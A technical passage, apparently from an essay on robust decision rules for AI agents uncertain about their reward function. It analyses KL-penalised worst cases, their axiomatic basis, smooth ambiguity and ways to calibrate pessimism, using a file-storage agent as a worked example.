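The six axioms allow many cost functions. Strzalecki narrows them down with Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. If two policies have the same return under some hypothesis, their ranking should not depend on what that return is. Andrews and colleagues connect this principle with pretesting. Suppose a researcher will choose between two estimators if her data pass a test, and use another procedure if they fail. Her choice between the estimators should not depend on what the other procedure is.

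Maximin violates the principle. Suppose one policy returns 10 under A and 3 under B, another returns 4 under both, and the two have the same return under C. If the shared return is 0, maximin ranks the policies equally. If it is 5, maximin ranks the second policy higher. The multiplier rule satisfies the principle because it ranks policies by the sum of p_i exp(−J_i/θ), where lower is better, and a shared term cancels from the comparison.

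This is useful to an agent that asks questions. If the engineer answers that C is false, the agent drops C and rescales the other probabilities, and its ranking of any two policies that agreed under C does not change. The agent can also ignore every hypothesis on which the policies it is comparing agree, which saves work when the list of hypotheses is long.

Still, there are situations in which a sensible agent might violate the principle. Suppose records from past requests establish that A has probability one third, but nobody knows how the remaining two thirds divide between B and C. One policy returns 10 under A and 0 under B, and another does the reverse. If both return 0 under C, the first offers a known chance of one third, and a cautious agent may prefer it. If both return 10 under C, the second offers a known chance of two thirds, and the same agent may now prefer that one. Only the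 shared return has changed. (Daniel Ellsberg described the same pattern with coloured balls in an urn.)

The agent in this example trusts some of its probabilities more than others, and a single KL penalty cannot represent that difference. To represent it, Andrews and colleagues propose constrained multiplier preferences, in which hard constraints fix whatever the decision maker trusts and the KL penalty applies to the rest. If the storage agent trusts the 0.70 for A and doubts only the split between B and C, Aggressive scores 5.43 at θ = 10, compared with 2.69 when the adversary can move all three probabilities. Moderate scores 6.46 and remains the choice.

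### Why the cost must be relative entropy

Strzalecki's Theorem 1 applies when at least three hypotheses can affect the ranking. Such a ranking is a multiplier preference, with θ = ∞ allowed, if and only if it satisfies the following axioms, none of which involves entropy or logarithms: the variational axioms, the sure-thing principle, and a further continuity axiom that holds automatically for a finite list of hypotheses.

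The proof combines two facts. The variational axioms make the score translation invariant, so that adding k to every return adds k to the score. The sure-thing principle, together with the other axioms, means that the ranking also has an additive score

Σ p_i φ(J_i(π))

for some increasing function φ, which uncertainty aversion makes concave. By translation invariance, replacing every J_i with J_i + k must leave the ranking unchanged. An additive score of this kind is unique up to its scale and its zero point, so for each k there are numbers α(k) > 0 and β(k) such that

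φ(x + k) = α(k) φ(x) + β(k)

for every x. Mathematicians call this a generalized Pexider equation. The solution is easy to see if φ is differentiable. Differentiating with respect to x gives φ′(x + k) = α(k) φ′(x), so a step of length k multiplies the slope by the same factor wherever the step begins. Only a constant or an exponential function behaves like that. Since φ is increasing and concave, its slope is positive and never rises, which leaves φ(x) = x and φ(x) = −exp(−x/θ), apart from scale and zero point. The first is the plain average. The second gives the soft minimum, and the variational formula turns the soft minimum into a worst case with a KL penalty.

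The argument fails with only two hypotheses. If two policies agree under one hypothesis, they can differ only under the other, so monotonicity already determines which is better. The sure-thing principle therefore adds no restriction, and penalties other than KL divergence remain possible.

The penalty is also less firmly fixed when returns are bounded. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that a variational ranking determines its penalty function uniquely if utilities are unbounded, but that otherwise a range of penalty functions can represent the same ranking. For example, if every return lies between −20 and 10, no distortion can lower the expected return by more than 30 points, so a penalty of 30 has the same effect as a penalty of 138. The theorem therefore fixes the agent's choices, but it fixes the penalty only for distortions the adversary might choose.

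How strongly the theorem supports the KL penalty depends on whether one accepts the two contested axioms. A designer who accepts both can use no other penalty within the variational class. A designer who wants an agent to trust some probabilities more than others, or to be equally cautious at every scale, has a reason to consider other penalties.

### A hard set and a KL ball

The simplest alternative lets the adversary choose from a set of distributions, with a penalty of 0 inside the set and infinity outside it. A variational ranking has this form exactly when it satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom. The hard worst case is the extreme example, in which the set contains every distribution over the hypotheses.

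Constraint preferences use a ball around the posterior p that contains every q with KL(q‖p) ≤ η. The radius η has no units, so doubling every return leaves the ranking unchanged without rescaling η. The coin in the earlier example causes no reversal either.

When we minimize the average return within the ball, the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint plays the role of the penalty's θ. Hansen and colleagues prove that any solution of the constraint problem also solves the penalty problem for some θ. The converse holds if the order of maximizing and minimizing doesn't matter. But as QuantEcon points out, the multiplier depends on the plan being evaluated, so no single θ reproduces the constraint problem's whole ranking of plans.

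For the storage agent at θ = 5, the adversary's best response to Moderate has a KL divergence of about 0.0405, so the matching KL ball has that radius.

| Policy | Penalty, θ = 5 | Ball, η = 0.0405 |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | −5.32 | 5.34 |
| Moderate | 6.34 | 6.14 |
| Cautious | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Both rules rank Moderate first, but they differ on which policy comes second. Against Aggressive, the penalized adversary gains enough from a large distortion to outweigh the penalty, and it raises the probability of C to 0.94. The constrained adversary reaches its KL limit at 0.12. The multiplier on the ball constraint is about 30 for Aggressive, six times its value for Moderate. The difference in ranking matters if Moderate is unavailable, because one agent would then delete the files and the other would not.

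The condition on the converse matters too. At θ = 10, the penalty selects Moderate from the three policies, and the matching radius is about 0.008. Over a KL ball of that radius, the worst-case value is 6.62 for Aggressive and 6.35 for Moderate, so the constraint selects Aggressive instead. The order of maximizing and minimizing matters at θ = 10 unless the agent is also allowed to mix its policies.

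The two rules also treat small gambles differently. Take two equally likely hypotheses and a policy that returns 3 + 2ε under one and 3 − ε under the other, compared with a sure 3. The multiplier rule accepts the gamble whenever ε is small enough, because its variance penalty shrinks with ε² and the average gain shrinks only with ε. With a KL ball of radius 0.1, the adversary can move about 0.22 of probability to the worse hypothesis, so the agent refuses the gamble at every positive ε. On QuantEcon's graphs, this appears as a kink in the indifference curves where returns are equal in all states. An agent that makes thousands of minor decisions can lose a lot of return by refusing every small gamble. A designer may still want it to refuse if those decisions all depend on the same misreading of her intentions.

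Economists mostly use the penalty in applications, and Strzalecki's explanation is that it is easier to work with.

### Chi-square and the mean-variance rule

Another option is to replace KL divergence with the chi-square divergence, Σ (q_i − p_i)²/p_i. Setting derivatives to zero gives the adversary's choice,

q_i = p_i [ 1 − (J_i − mean)/(2θ) ]

and the score is the mean minus variance/(4θ). This is exact, and not an approximation for mild pessimism, but Hashidate's Proposition 3.3 attaches a condition. The highest return must exceed the mean by less than 2θ. Beyond that point the formula would give the best hypothesis a negative probability.

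When the condition fails, the mean-variance formula can give a value lower than any return the policy can have. In an example adapted from Hashidate, two equally likely hypotheses give returns of 6 and −6, with θ = 1. The formula gives −9. The adversary's true minimum is −5, which comes from putting all the weight on the bad hypothesis, for a return of −6 plus a penalty of 1.

Within the limit, the chi-square cost does not distinguish a rare disaster from a rare windfall. The earlier pair of policies have the same mean and variance, but one has a rare return of 1 and the other a rare return of 19. At θ = 5 both score 9.55 under chi-square, whereas the KL penalty ranks the second higher. Hashidate traces the difference to skew, using a family of divergences that contains both and is scaled so that variance has the same coefficient throughout. When θ is large, the coefficient on the third cumulant,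 which measures skew, is 1/6 for KL(q‖p), 0 for chi-square and 1/3 for the reversed divergence KL(p‖q). A designer who worries mainly about unlikely catastrophes therefore has a reason to avoid chi-square, though that reason alone does not single out KL(q‖p).

### Charging for misfit to the data

All of these costs start from a posterior, or at least from a set of plausible distributions. For a large neural network that predicts human preferences, a trustworthy posterior may be out of reach, but it is easy to compute how badly a candidate reward function fits the preference data. The adversary could pay for that instead. Let L_i be the loss of reward function R_i, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the recorded preferences, and let L_min be the lowest loss on the list. The score is

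min_i [ J_i(π) + θ (L_i − L_min) ]

This is also a variational preference, with c(q) = θ Σ q_i (L_i − L_min). The penalty is linear in q and is zero when all the weight is on the best-fitting reward function. Because it is linear, the adversary can always reach the worst case by putting all its weight on a single reward function.

The misfit charge is closely related to the KL penalty. If every hypothesis was equally probable before the data, Bayes' rule makes L_i − L_min equal to log(p_max/p_i), where p_max is the largest posterior probability. The KL penalty for putting all the weight on hypothesis i is θ log(1/p_i), which differs from the misfit charge only by a constant. The KL adversary can also choose mixtures, which can lower the score further. After adjustment for the constant, the misfit score lies between V_θ and V_θ + θ log n, where n is the number of hypotheses.

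The gap is large enough to change decisions. If the storage agent's probabilities came from data in this way, then at θ = 10 deleting the files (Aggressive) would score 6.39 and compressing them (Moderate) would score 7.00, so the agent would still choose Moderate. It would switch to Aggressive above a θ of about 10.2, whereas with the KL penalty it chooses Moderate until θ reaches about 28. As θ grows, the misfit score approaches the return under the best-fitting reward function, which for Aggressive is 10, rather than the average of 7.5. An agent with high trust in its data would then act as if A were certain, ignoring the 5% chance that the files are the only copies.

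The effect of more data depends on whether the designer sums or averages the loss over the recorded comparisons. If she sums it, the adversary's penalty for choosing a reward function that fits slightly worse on each comparison keeps growing with the data, much as a posterior would concentrate. If she averages it, as training code often does, the penalty levels off, and the agent is no less pessimistic after a million comparisons than after a thousand unless she also raises θ.

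## Aversion to uncertainty about the reward and aversion to risky outcomes

An agent can follow the multiplier rule without any adversary. The soft minimum is −θ log Σ p_i exp(−J_i(π)/θ), and −θ log x falls as x rises. The policy with the highest V_θ is therefore also the policy with the highest value of

Σ p_i [ −exp(−J_i(π)/θ) ]

This is an ordinary expected utility. The agent trusts the posterior p, converts each return x into −exp(−x/θ), and takes the average. For the storage agent at θ = 10, the expected utilities are −0.53 for Moderate, −0.74 for Cautious and −0.76 for Aggressive. The soft minimums of 6.43, 3.00 and 2.69 give the same ranking.

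Economists use the same exponential function to describe an investor with constant absolute risk aversion, whose willingness to take a given gamble does not depend on her wealth. Her coefficient of risk aversion is 1/θ. This raises the question of whether the penalized worst case is a response to uncertainty about the reward or just risk aversion.

### The case for calling it risk aversion

The argument has three premises:

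1. For someone who builds an agent, an attitude to uncertainty amounts to the choices it produces. If two rules rank every policy alike, they express the same attitude.
2. Ranking policies by V_θ is the same as ranking them by the expectation of −exp(−J_i(π)/θ) under p.
3. An agent that maximizes the expectation of a concave function of its payoff, with fixed probabilities, is risk-averse, and its choices need no further explanation.

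It follows that V_θ is risk aversion and that the adversary is a figure of speech.

The conclusion would matter to a designer because a reward function can already include her attitude to risk. If she thinks losing two files is more than twice as bad as losing one, she can write that into the reward. An agent that applied a concave function to this reward would be more cautious than she asked, even if it had no uncertainty about the reward function.

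Strzalecki accepts the second premise but points out that when the hypothesis alone determines the payoff, no choice can distinguish a multiplier agent from an expected-utility maximizer. Distinguishing them requires a second source of uncertainty.

The third premise is the weak point. An ordinary risk-averse agent applies its concave function to the reward it collects. The multiplier rule applies the function to J_i(π), which is an average over random outcomes, so it doesn't penalize a policy whose outcomes vary widely under each hypothesis. The storage example doesn't show this difference because it lists only the average return under each hypothesis.

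### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg's best-known example has two sources of uncertainty, both urns. Urn I contains 100 balls, each red or black, in an unknown proportion. Urn II contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A bet pays $100 if the ball drawn from an urn is the colour the bettor named, and nothing otherwise.

Most people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn. But most of them strictly prefer a bet on red from urn II to a bet on red from urn I.

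No expected-utility maximizer can have all of these preferences. Let q be the probability she gives to red from urn I, and u her utility for money. If she is indifferent between the colours, then

q u(100) + (1 − q) u(0) = (1 − q) u(100) + q u(0)

so q is one half. The bets on urn I then offer the same prizes with the same probabilities as the bets on urn II, and they have the same expected utility. More risk aversion doesn't help, because a more concave u lowers the value of both bets equally.

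The multiplier rule does allow the preference. We can treat the colour drawn from urn I as the state whose probabilities the adversary can change, and the draw from urn II as a lottery with known odds. A bet on urn II has an expected utility of ½u(100) + ½u(0) whichever colour comes out of urn I, so the adversary gains nothing by changing the probabilities. A bet on urn I pays in only one of the two states, so its soft minimum is below the average for every finite θ.

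Strzalecki proposes to measure the two attitudes separately. An experimenter first asks what sure sum a person would accept in place of a bet on urn II, and infers the curvature of u from the answer. The experimenter then infers θ from the sum the person would accept in place of a bet on urn I. If both attitudes were ordinary risk aversion, the two sums would always be equal.

### Two sources without known odds

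The distinction is less clear for an AI system than it is for the urns. The storage agent has no certified probability that a server will fail during a compression job. It has to estimate that probability too, so both sources of uncertainty are subjective.

Strzalecki's Theorem 3 covers this case. It takes two sources, a and b, and has no objective lotteries. Here a can be what happens in the environment and b can be which reward hypothesis is true. The theorem characterizes rankings of the form

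V(f) = min_q [ Σ q(b) · E_a[ u(f(a, b)) ] + θ · KL(q‖p) ]

where f gives a consequence for each combination of a and b, p is the agent's reference distribution over b, and the sum becomes an integral if b is continuous. E_a is a plain expectation under the agent's own probabilities for a. The agent thus averages over one source and takes a penalized worst case over the other. If u is the reward, V_θ has exactly this form.

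A ranking has the multiplier form if and only if it satisfies nine axioms, most of which come from earlier work by Haluk Ergin and Faruk Gul. Two of the nine axioms distinguish the multiplier rule from the other rules in the class that Ergin and Gul studied.

**Second-order risk aversion** requires that if two options depend only on b and are equally good, letting an event in a decide which one the agent gets is at least as good as either. This is like the earlier coin toss between Aggressive and Moderate, except that the coin's probability is now the agent's own estimate.

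**Weak independence** is the counterpart of weak certainty independence, but it uses an event in a instead of the biased coin. The substitute may vary with a but not with b.

The theorem does not strictly cover a finite list such as A, B and C, because it requires that any event can be divided into parts with any smaller probability. A continuous family of reward functions can satisfy this requirement. Strzalecki's Theorem 1 gives the same rule for a finite list with at least three hypotheses that matter, but it assumes known odds for the outcomes.

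A sceptic can still call the agent "second-order risk averse", meaning that it has a single posterior, no aversion to variation in outcomes and some aversion to variation across hypotheses. That description is correct, and Strzalecki classifies multiplier preferences both with models that alter the probabilities and with models that keep them and add extra aversion to one source of uncertainty. But the sceptic can no longer say that the agent merely dislikes risky outcomes. The objection that it overrides the designer's attitude to risk also fails, because once the hypothesis is fixed, the agent ranks policies by expected reward, as its designer intended.

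### A coin and a guess

To see how the two aversions differ, suppose two reward hypotheses are equally likely. A policy called Coin earns 10 or 0 depending on a fair coin flip, whichever hypothesis is true. Another policy, Guess, earns 10 for certain under one hypothesis and 0 under the other.

Coin's return is 5 under both hypotheses, so its soft minimum is 5 at every θ. Guess is the same as either action in the earlier hedging example, so it scores 2.83 at θ = 5. If the worst case is also taken over the probabilities of outcomes, with the same penalty, Coin scores 2.83 too, as the coin toss between the two actions did in that example.

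| Penalty of θ = 5 on | Coin | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source | 5 | 5 |
| Reward hypotheses only | 5 | 2.83 |
| Outcomes only | 2.83 | 5 |
| Both sources | 2.83 | 2.83 |

Ordinary risk aversion corresponds to the bottom row, and V_θ to the row for reward hypotheses only.

By the agent's own probabilities, Guess and Coin each earn 10 half the time and nothing the other half, so a Bayesian can object that the agent has no reason to prefer Coin. One possible reason is that only Guess's average depends on the posterior. If the favourable hypothesis deserved a weight of 0.3, Guess would average 3 and Coin would still average 5. This justifies preferring Coin only if the agent trusts the coin more than the posterior, and an agent with a poor model of its environment might have no grounds for that.

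The policies also differ when the task is repeated. Over 100 independent runs, Coin's total reward has a variance of 2,500. If the agent misreads the designer, it repeats the mistake in every run, so Guess earns either 1,000 or nothing, and its variance is 250,000. With θ = 5 on the reward hypotheses only, Coin's total scores 500 and Guess's scores 3.47. With the same penalty on both the hypotheses and the outcomes, they score 283 and 3.47. An agent with ordinary risk aversion over its total reward would therefore strongly prefer Coin too. Where the penalty applies matters most for tasks that the agent does only once or a few times.

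Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, find the same effect in reverse when they shorten the decision period for an investment with an unknown growth rate and random shocks. The variance due to shocks shrinks in proportion to the length of the period, but the variance due to the unknown growth rate shrinks with the square of that length. With a fixed penalty, the adjustment for doubt about the growth rate therefore becomes negligible compared with the adjustment for doubt about the shocks.

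Distinguishing between sources also helps with the earlier example. There, past requests settled only the probability of A, at one third, and a single KL penalty could not reproduce a preference for known chances. Suppose the agent considers two equally likely accounts of those requests. In one, the remaining probability of two thirds belongs to B, and in the other it belongs to C. The agent averages over A, B and C within each account and applies a penalty of θ = 5 only to its weights on the accounts.

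| | Shared return under C is 0 | Shared return under C is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 under A, 0 under B | 3.33 | 5.63 |
| 0 under A, 10 under B | 2.30 | 6.67 |

The agent now prefers the known chance in both columns. The sure-thing principle still holds for the accounts but fails for A, B and C. So how a designer divides uncertainty between the layers can change what the agent does, even if the overall probabilities stay the same.

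### A penalty on each layer

An agent can partly distrust both layers. In *Recursive robust estimation and control without commitment* (2005; final version 2007), Hansen and Sargent give each layer its own penalty. Their decision maker must estimate a hidden state, such as which of two models of inflation and unemployment is correct. One penalty applies to changes in what happens given the hidden state, and the other to changes in the probabilities of the hidden state.

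For reward hypotheses, let G be the total reward that a policy collects in a single run. Its average under hypothesis i is J_i(π). Write E_i for the average over outcomes under that hypothesis, θ₁ for the penalty on outcome probabilities and θ₂ for the penalty on the posterior. The two-parameter criterion first computes a cautious value for each hypothesis,

v_i = −θ₁ log E_i[ exp(−G/θ₁) ]

and then takes a soft minimum of these values:

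V = −θ₂ log Σ p_i exp(−v_i/θ₂)

When θ₁ is infinite, this reduces to V_θ with θ = θ₂. In the storage example, a finite θ₁ represents doubt about the agent's model of the servers, and a finite θ₂ represents doubt about the probabilities assigned to what the engineer might have meant.

Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021) axiomatize a related criterion in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*. They distinguish models that a decision maker has substantive reasons to consider from nearby distributions that no theory supports. The nearby distributions matter because every model she considers may be wrong. Their entropic criterion takes a hard minimum over the models she considers, and it is the limit of the two-parameter criterion as θ₂ falls to zero. Hashidate studies the averaged form above, which he takes from a later version of their paper.

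### When the two layers collapse

If θ₁ and θ₂ have the same value θ, the exponential in the second step undoes the logarithm in the first. Since exp(−v_i/θ) equals E_i[exp(−G/θ)], the criterion becomes

V = −θ log Σ p_i E_i[ exp(−G/θ) ]

This is ordinary exponential risk aversion over the total reward. It depends only on the probability of each amount of reward once both sources of uncertainty are combined, so Coin and Guess both score 2.83.

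The chain rule for relative entropy explains the same result from the adversary's side. Let P be the agent's joint distribution over hypotheses and outcomes, and Q the adversary's. Write q for the adversary's weights on the hypotheses, and Q_i and P_i for the two distributions of outcomes under hypothesis i. Then

KL(Q‖P) = KL(q‖p) + Σ q_i KL(Q_i‖P_i)

If the adversary is penalized θ for each unit of joint divergence, both terms have weight θ, whereas the two-parameter criterion weights the first term by θ₂ and the second by θ₁.

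Hansen and Sargent already knew that equal penalties merge into one. Hashidate proves that unequal penalties never do, assuming only that more than one model has positive weight. Suppose a single coefficient on the KL divergence reproduced the combined penalty. It would have to equal θ₂ when the adversary changes only the weights on the models, and θ₁ when it changes only the probabilities of outcomes, so a single coefficient is possible only if θ₁ = θ₂.

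This proof is about the charge, and two different charges could in principle produce the same ranking. Hashidate rules this out whenever disagreement between the models accounts for a larger share of the variance for some options than for others. For the case where the share is the same for all options, he gives an example in which the collapse still fails.

### How cautious the agent appears

If the penalties differ, an observer who assumes a single penalty will infer different values from different choices. Let R be the share of an option's variance that comes from disagreement between the models about its average payoff. Hashidate shows that for small stakes the apparent penalty θ′ satisfies

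1/θ′ = (1 − R)/θ₁ + R/θ₂

His example is an investor with two equally weighted forecasts. One gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to a boom, a normal year and a crash, and the other gives 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. The forecasts agree about a normal year, so a claim that pays one unit of utility in a normal year has R = 0. For a claim that pays in a boom, disagreement accounts for about 10% of the variance. With θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 3, the apparent penalty is 1.00 for the first claim and 1.06 for the second. The difference is small because the forecasts disagree only moderately, but it means that no single penalty fits both claims.

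The small-stakes calculation uses only the mean and variance of the reward under each hypothesis, so it also works when the hypotheses disagree about the reward. Coin has R = 0 and Guess has R = 1. A third policy, Hunch, earns 10 with probability 0.8 under one hypothesis and 0.2 under the other, so its average returns are 8 and 2, which gives R = 0.36. All three policies earn 10 half the time overall, but their soft minimums differ at θ = 5.

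| Policy | Share of variance from disagreement | V_θ at θ = 5 | Same penalty on both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0 | 5.00 | 2.83 |
| Hunch | 0.36 | 4.15 | 2.83 |
| Guess | 1 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

An agent with equal penalties cannot respond to disagreement between the reward hypotheses if the overall distribution of reward stays the same. Hashidate makes the corresponding point about forecasts and accepts the loss in exchange for a simpler criterion. That seems like a lot to give up if the designer adopted the penalty because she feared that the agent would misread her.

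She could also penalize risky outcomes by accident. Suppose a program estimates V_θ by repeatedly drawing a reward hypothesis, simulating one run and averaging exp(−G/θ) over the draws. It would score Coin at 2.83, because applying the exponential to single outcomes penalizes their risk as much as uncertainty about the reward. To estimate V_θ, the program has to average G over many runs under each hypothesis before it applies the exponential.

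### Different forecasts and different rewards

Hashidate's models differ in the probabilities they assign to outcomes such as a boom, but a boom has the same payoff whichever forecast is right. Reward hypotheses can assign different payoffs to the same outcome. When the storage agent deletes a file, the effect on the servers is the same under A and C, but the reward is very different.

The collapse formula also holds when G depends on the hypothesis, because the chain-rule argument involves only probabilities and the adversary's penalty. In the case of equal penalties, Hansen and Sargent allow utility to depend on the hidden state and still obtain a single penalty on the joint distribution. If utility does not depend on the hidden state, they can simplify further and use only the averaged forecast of observable events. An agent with several reward hypotheses cannot make this further simplification,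 because a forecast of what will happen to the files does not determine the reward.

Hashidate's uniqueness theorems do not automatically carry over to reward hypotheses, because he proves them for a finite set of states, models that give every state a positive probability, and payoffs that do not depend on the model. One of these theorems is that the exponential is the only continuous, increasing function for the outer layer that makes the criterion collapse for every set of models.

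For two equally likely reward hypotheses, though, the argument from the urns shows that a single penalty cannot replace unequal ones. Suppose that a single penalty and a single set of probabilities reproduced all the agent's scores. The agent is indifferent between Guess and its mirror image, which earns 10 under the other hypothesis, so each hypothesis must have probability one half. It is also indifferent to swapping heads and tails in Coin, so heads must have probability one half too. Coin and Guess would then have the same score, but the two-parameter criterion gives them different scores because it uses θ₁ for Coin and θ₂ for Guess.

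Hansen and Sargent show that if the adversary chooses again at every step and payoffs depend on the hidden state, the worst-case beliefs about that state at one date can conflict with those at the next. Discounting has the same effect. V_θ avoids the conflict because its adversary chooses only once.

### Smooth ambiguity

The soft minimum also belongs to a family of rules that Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji introduced in 2005 under the name smooth ambiguity. For reward hypotheses, their rule ranks policies by

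Σ p_i φ(J_i(π))

where φ is an increasing function, and a concave φ expresses aversion to ambiguity. With φ(x) = −exp(−x/θ), the ranking is the same as that of V_θ.

Hansen and Miao derive this connection from two robustness problems. In the first, the adversary can change the joint distribution of parameters and outcomes, subject to a single KL penalty, and the solution is exponential risk aversion under the averaged forecast. In the second, the adversary can change only the prior over parameters, and the solution is smooth ambiguity with an exponential φ. V_θ corresponds to the second problem, with reward hypotheses in place of parameters.

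By the argument behind Strzalecki's Theorem 1, the exponential function and the plain average are the only choices of φ that can be interpreted as a penalized adversary. With other functions, the agent's caution changes with the level of return. For example, take φ(x) = log(1 + x) and the Guess policy, which returns 10 or 0 under two equally likely hypotheses. An agent with this φ values Guess at 2.32 and prefers a sure return of 4. If we add 100 to every return, it values Guess at 104.88 and prefers it to a sure 104. With the exponential function at θ = 5, the values are 2.83 and 102.83, so the agent prefers the sure return both times. Xue's weaker axiom also allows caution to change with the level of return. In both cases this is a problem if the zero point of the reward is arbitrary, because moving it can change which policy the agent prefers.

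Smooth ambiguity and the penalized adversary lead to the same policy for a given p and θ, but they differ on how θ should be revised. If θ reflects the designer's dislike of variation across hypotheses, she has no reason to change it when more evidence arrives. If θ reflects how much she trusts the posterior, she should set it higher for a posterior based on thousands of checked answers than for one based on a guess about what engineers usually want. Under either interpretation, the agent becomes less cautious as the posterior concentrates on one hypothesis, because the differences between the J_i(π) then have little effect on the score.

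## Setting the degree of pessimism

The agent needs a numerical value for θ, whether θ stands for the designer's trust in the posterior or her dislike of variation across hypotheses. Among the three unmixed policies in the storage example, Aggressive scores highest when θ is above about 28, Moderate when θ is between about 0.33 and 28, and Cautious when θ is below about 0.33.

The lower threshold depends almost entirely on C. When θ is small, Moderate's score is close to its return under C plus θ log(1/0.05), or 2 + 3.0θ. Cautious always scores 3, so the two policies tie at θ = 1/3.0. At the upper threshold, B drops out because Aggressive and Moderate both return 6 under it, which leaves

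0.70 (e^(−7/θ) − e^(−10/θ)) = 0.05 (e^(20/θ) − e^(−2/θ))

The left side is Aggressive's advantage under A and the right side is its disadvantage under C, both in exponential utility. The solution is sensitive to the probability of C. If that probability were 0.02 instead of 0.05, with the difference going to A, the threshold would fall from 28 to about 12. If it were above about 0.09, the plain average would favor Moderate and no θ would select Aggressive. An engineer who is unsure about θ in this range may gain more from checking the probability of C than from refining θ.

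If the agent may randomize between policies, it switches gradually, giving Aggressive some probability once θ passes about 7.7 and choosing it with certainty only above about 46.

### When an unlikely hypothesis dominates

A rule of thumb helps when there are too many policies and hypotheses to work out thresholds. Suppose a policy has the same return under every hypothesis except one, which has a small probability p_i and under which the policy loses L points. The adversary's weights on the other hypotheses together and on the bad one are then in the ratio

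(1 − p_i) : p_i exp(L/θ)

The adversary puts half its weight on the unlikely hypothesis when the loss L is θ log((1 − p_i)/p_i), which is about θ log(1/p_i) for small p_i. With a larger loss, the adversary puts most of its weight there, and each further point of loss lowers the score by more than half a point.

Aggressive returns 26 to 30 points less under C than under B and A, so C should start to dominate when θ is about 9 or 10. The adversary's exact weight on C at θ = 10 is 0.48. If C had a probability of one in a million, θ would have to fall to about 2 before C started to dominate.

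A hypothesis can change the choice well before it dominates the score. At θ = 28, the adversary puts only 13% of the weight on C when evaluating Aggressive, but this is enough to cancel Aggressive's 1-point lead in average return.

### Distortions that data could not expose

Economists often set θ by asking which worst cases a statistician could rule out. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, give the theory behind this. The procedure has four steps:

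1. Choose a θ, solve the decision problem and find the adversary's worst-case model.
2. Imagine a statistician who has as much data as the decision maker, gives the original model and the worst-case model equal prior probability, and picks whichever is more probable after seeing the data.
3. Calculate how often she would pick the worst-case model when the original is true, and the reverse. The average of the two is the detection-error probability.
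4. Lower θ until this probability falls to a chosen level, such as 10%.

An error probability near 50% means that the data barely distinguish the models, so guarding against the worst case is reasonable. A probability near zero means that the decision maker is guarding against a model that her own data contradict.

QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?* uses 235 quarters of data on US consumption. In the first model, log consumption is a random walk with normally distributed shocks, and the adversary shifts the mean of every shock by w standard deviations. The detection-error probability is then Φ(−|w|√235/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 10% error probability allows a shift of about 0.17 standard deviations per quarter, which corresponds to θ = 6.0. If consumption returns to a trend after each shock, the same 10% corresponds to θ = 1.2. At θ = 6.0 in this second model,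 the error probability would be about 40%, so equal values of θ can represent very different amounts of doubt.

Anderson and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error for models in which the exact error is hard to calculate. In the consumption example the bound is ½ exp(−235w²/8), which gives 22% where the true error is 10%. Treating the bound as the error itself would therefore allow too much pessimism. They also concede that they deliberately made the statistical problem too simple, since it compares only two models, treats both mistakes as equally bad, and makes the statistician choose after a fixed amount of data. They still find it useful as a limit on how much caution is reasonable.

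The method transfers poorly to reward hypotheses. Each quarter brings a new draw from the process that generates consumption, so evidence against a wrong model accumulates. The true reward is drawn only once, before the storage agent starts work, and the agent never sees it. Even if someone revealed it, a statistician would have a single observation with which to choose between p and the tilted posterior q*. With q* tilted against Aggressive at θ = 10, she would choose wrongly 28% of the time. Requiring an error rate of at least 10% would allow θ to fall to about 6, however long the agent had been running. Revealing the reward would also make the test unnecessary, because everyone would then know what the engineer meant.

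Extensions to hidden quantities don't remove this problem. *Robust hidden Markov LQG problems* (2010) uses detection-error probabilities to set the penalties in models with hidden states, but it relies on a sequence of signals, and the servers send none about the engineer's intentions. *Robustness and Ambiguity in Continuous Time* (2011) applies detection theory to a decision maker who also doubts her prior over hidden states or parameters, but she faces the same kind of uncertainty repeatedly.

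A designer could get repeated draws by using the same inference method on many requests and later asking each engineer what she meant. At θ = 10, a statistician with 20 such answers would confuse p with Aggressive's q* at most 2% of the time, but with Moderate's q* about 40% of the time. The same θ would therefore look far too pessimistic for Aggressive and acceptable for Moderate. This test assumes that the earlier requests resemble the new one.

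### Choices between known and unknown urns

Another approach is to measure θ from people's choices. Strzalecki compares the sure sums that a person would accept in place of $100 bets on the known and unknown urns. If her utility for money is linear, she values the bet on the known urn at $50. If she values the bet on the unknown urn at $45, her θ is about $250.

Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring ambiguity attitude*, avoid the need to measure utility for money. They ask what chance r of winning from a known urn is as good as a bet on an unknown urn with balls of two colours. If the person is indifferent between the colours and the prize has a utility of 15, θ solves

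exp(−15r/θ) = ½ + ½ exp(−15/θ)

An r of one half implies an infinite θ, and a lower r implies a finite one.

They applied this to surveys of about 1,900 Dutch and 3,300 American participants. One randomly selected choice was played for real, with a prize of 15 euros or dollars.

| | Dutch sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Median r | 40.6% | 47.0% |
| θ implied by the median r | about 20 | about 60 |
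| Ambiguity seeking | 22.6% | 35.9% |

Ambiguity-seeking respondents preferred the unknown urn to a known urn with even odds. No positive θ can represent this preference, because a penalized adversary never raises a bet's score above its average. Baillon and colleagues represent it by allowing θ to be negative, which turns the adversary into a helper. A designer who wants to give the agent her own θ might therefore find that no positive value fits her preferences.

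Even a clear measurement of θ must be scaled to the agent's rewards. The Dutch median of 20 was estimated for a prize worth 15 points. If the engineer treats one point of the agent's reward as one euro, θ = 20 selects Moderate. But Aggressive's returns span 30 points, twice the value of the prize. If she scales θ to match, it becomes about 40 and the agent deletes the files. It is also unclear why attitudes to a 15-euro bet should govern decisions that risk losing audit records. In both samples, people with more education or higher incomes were closer to neutral, which may mean that some of the measured aversion is a mistake a designer would not want to copy.

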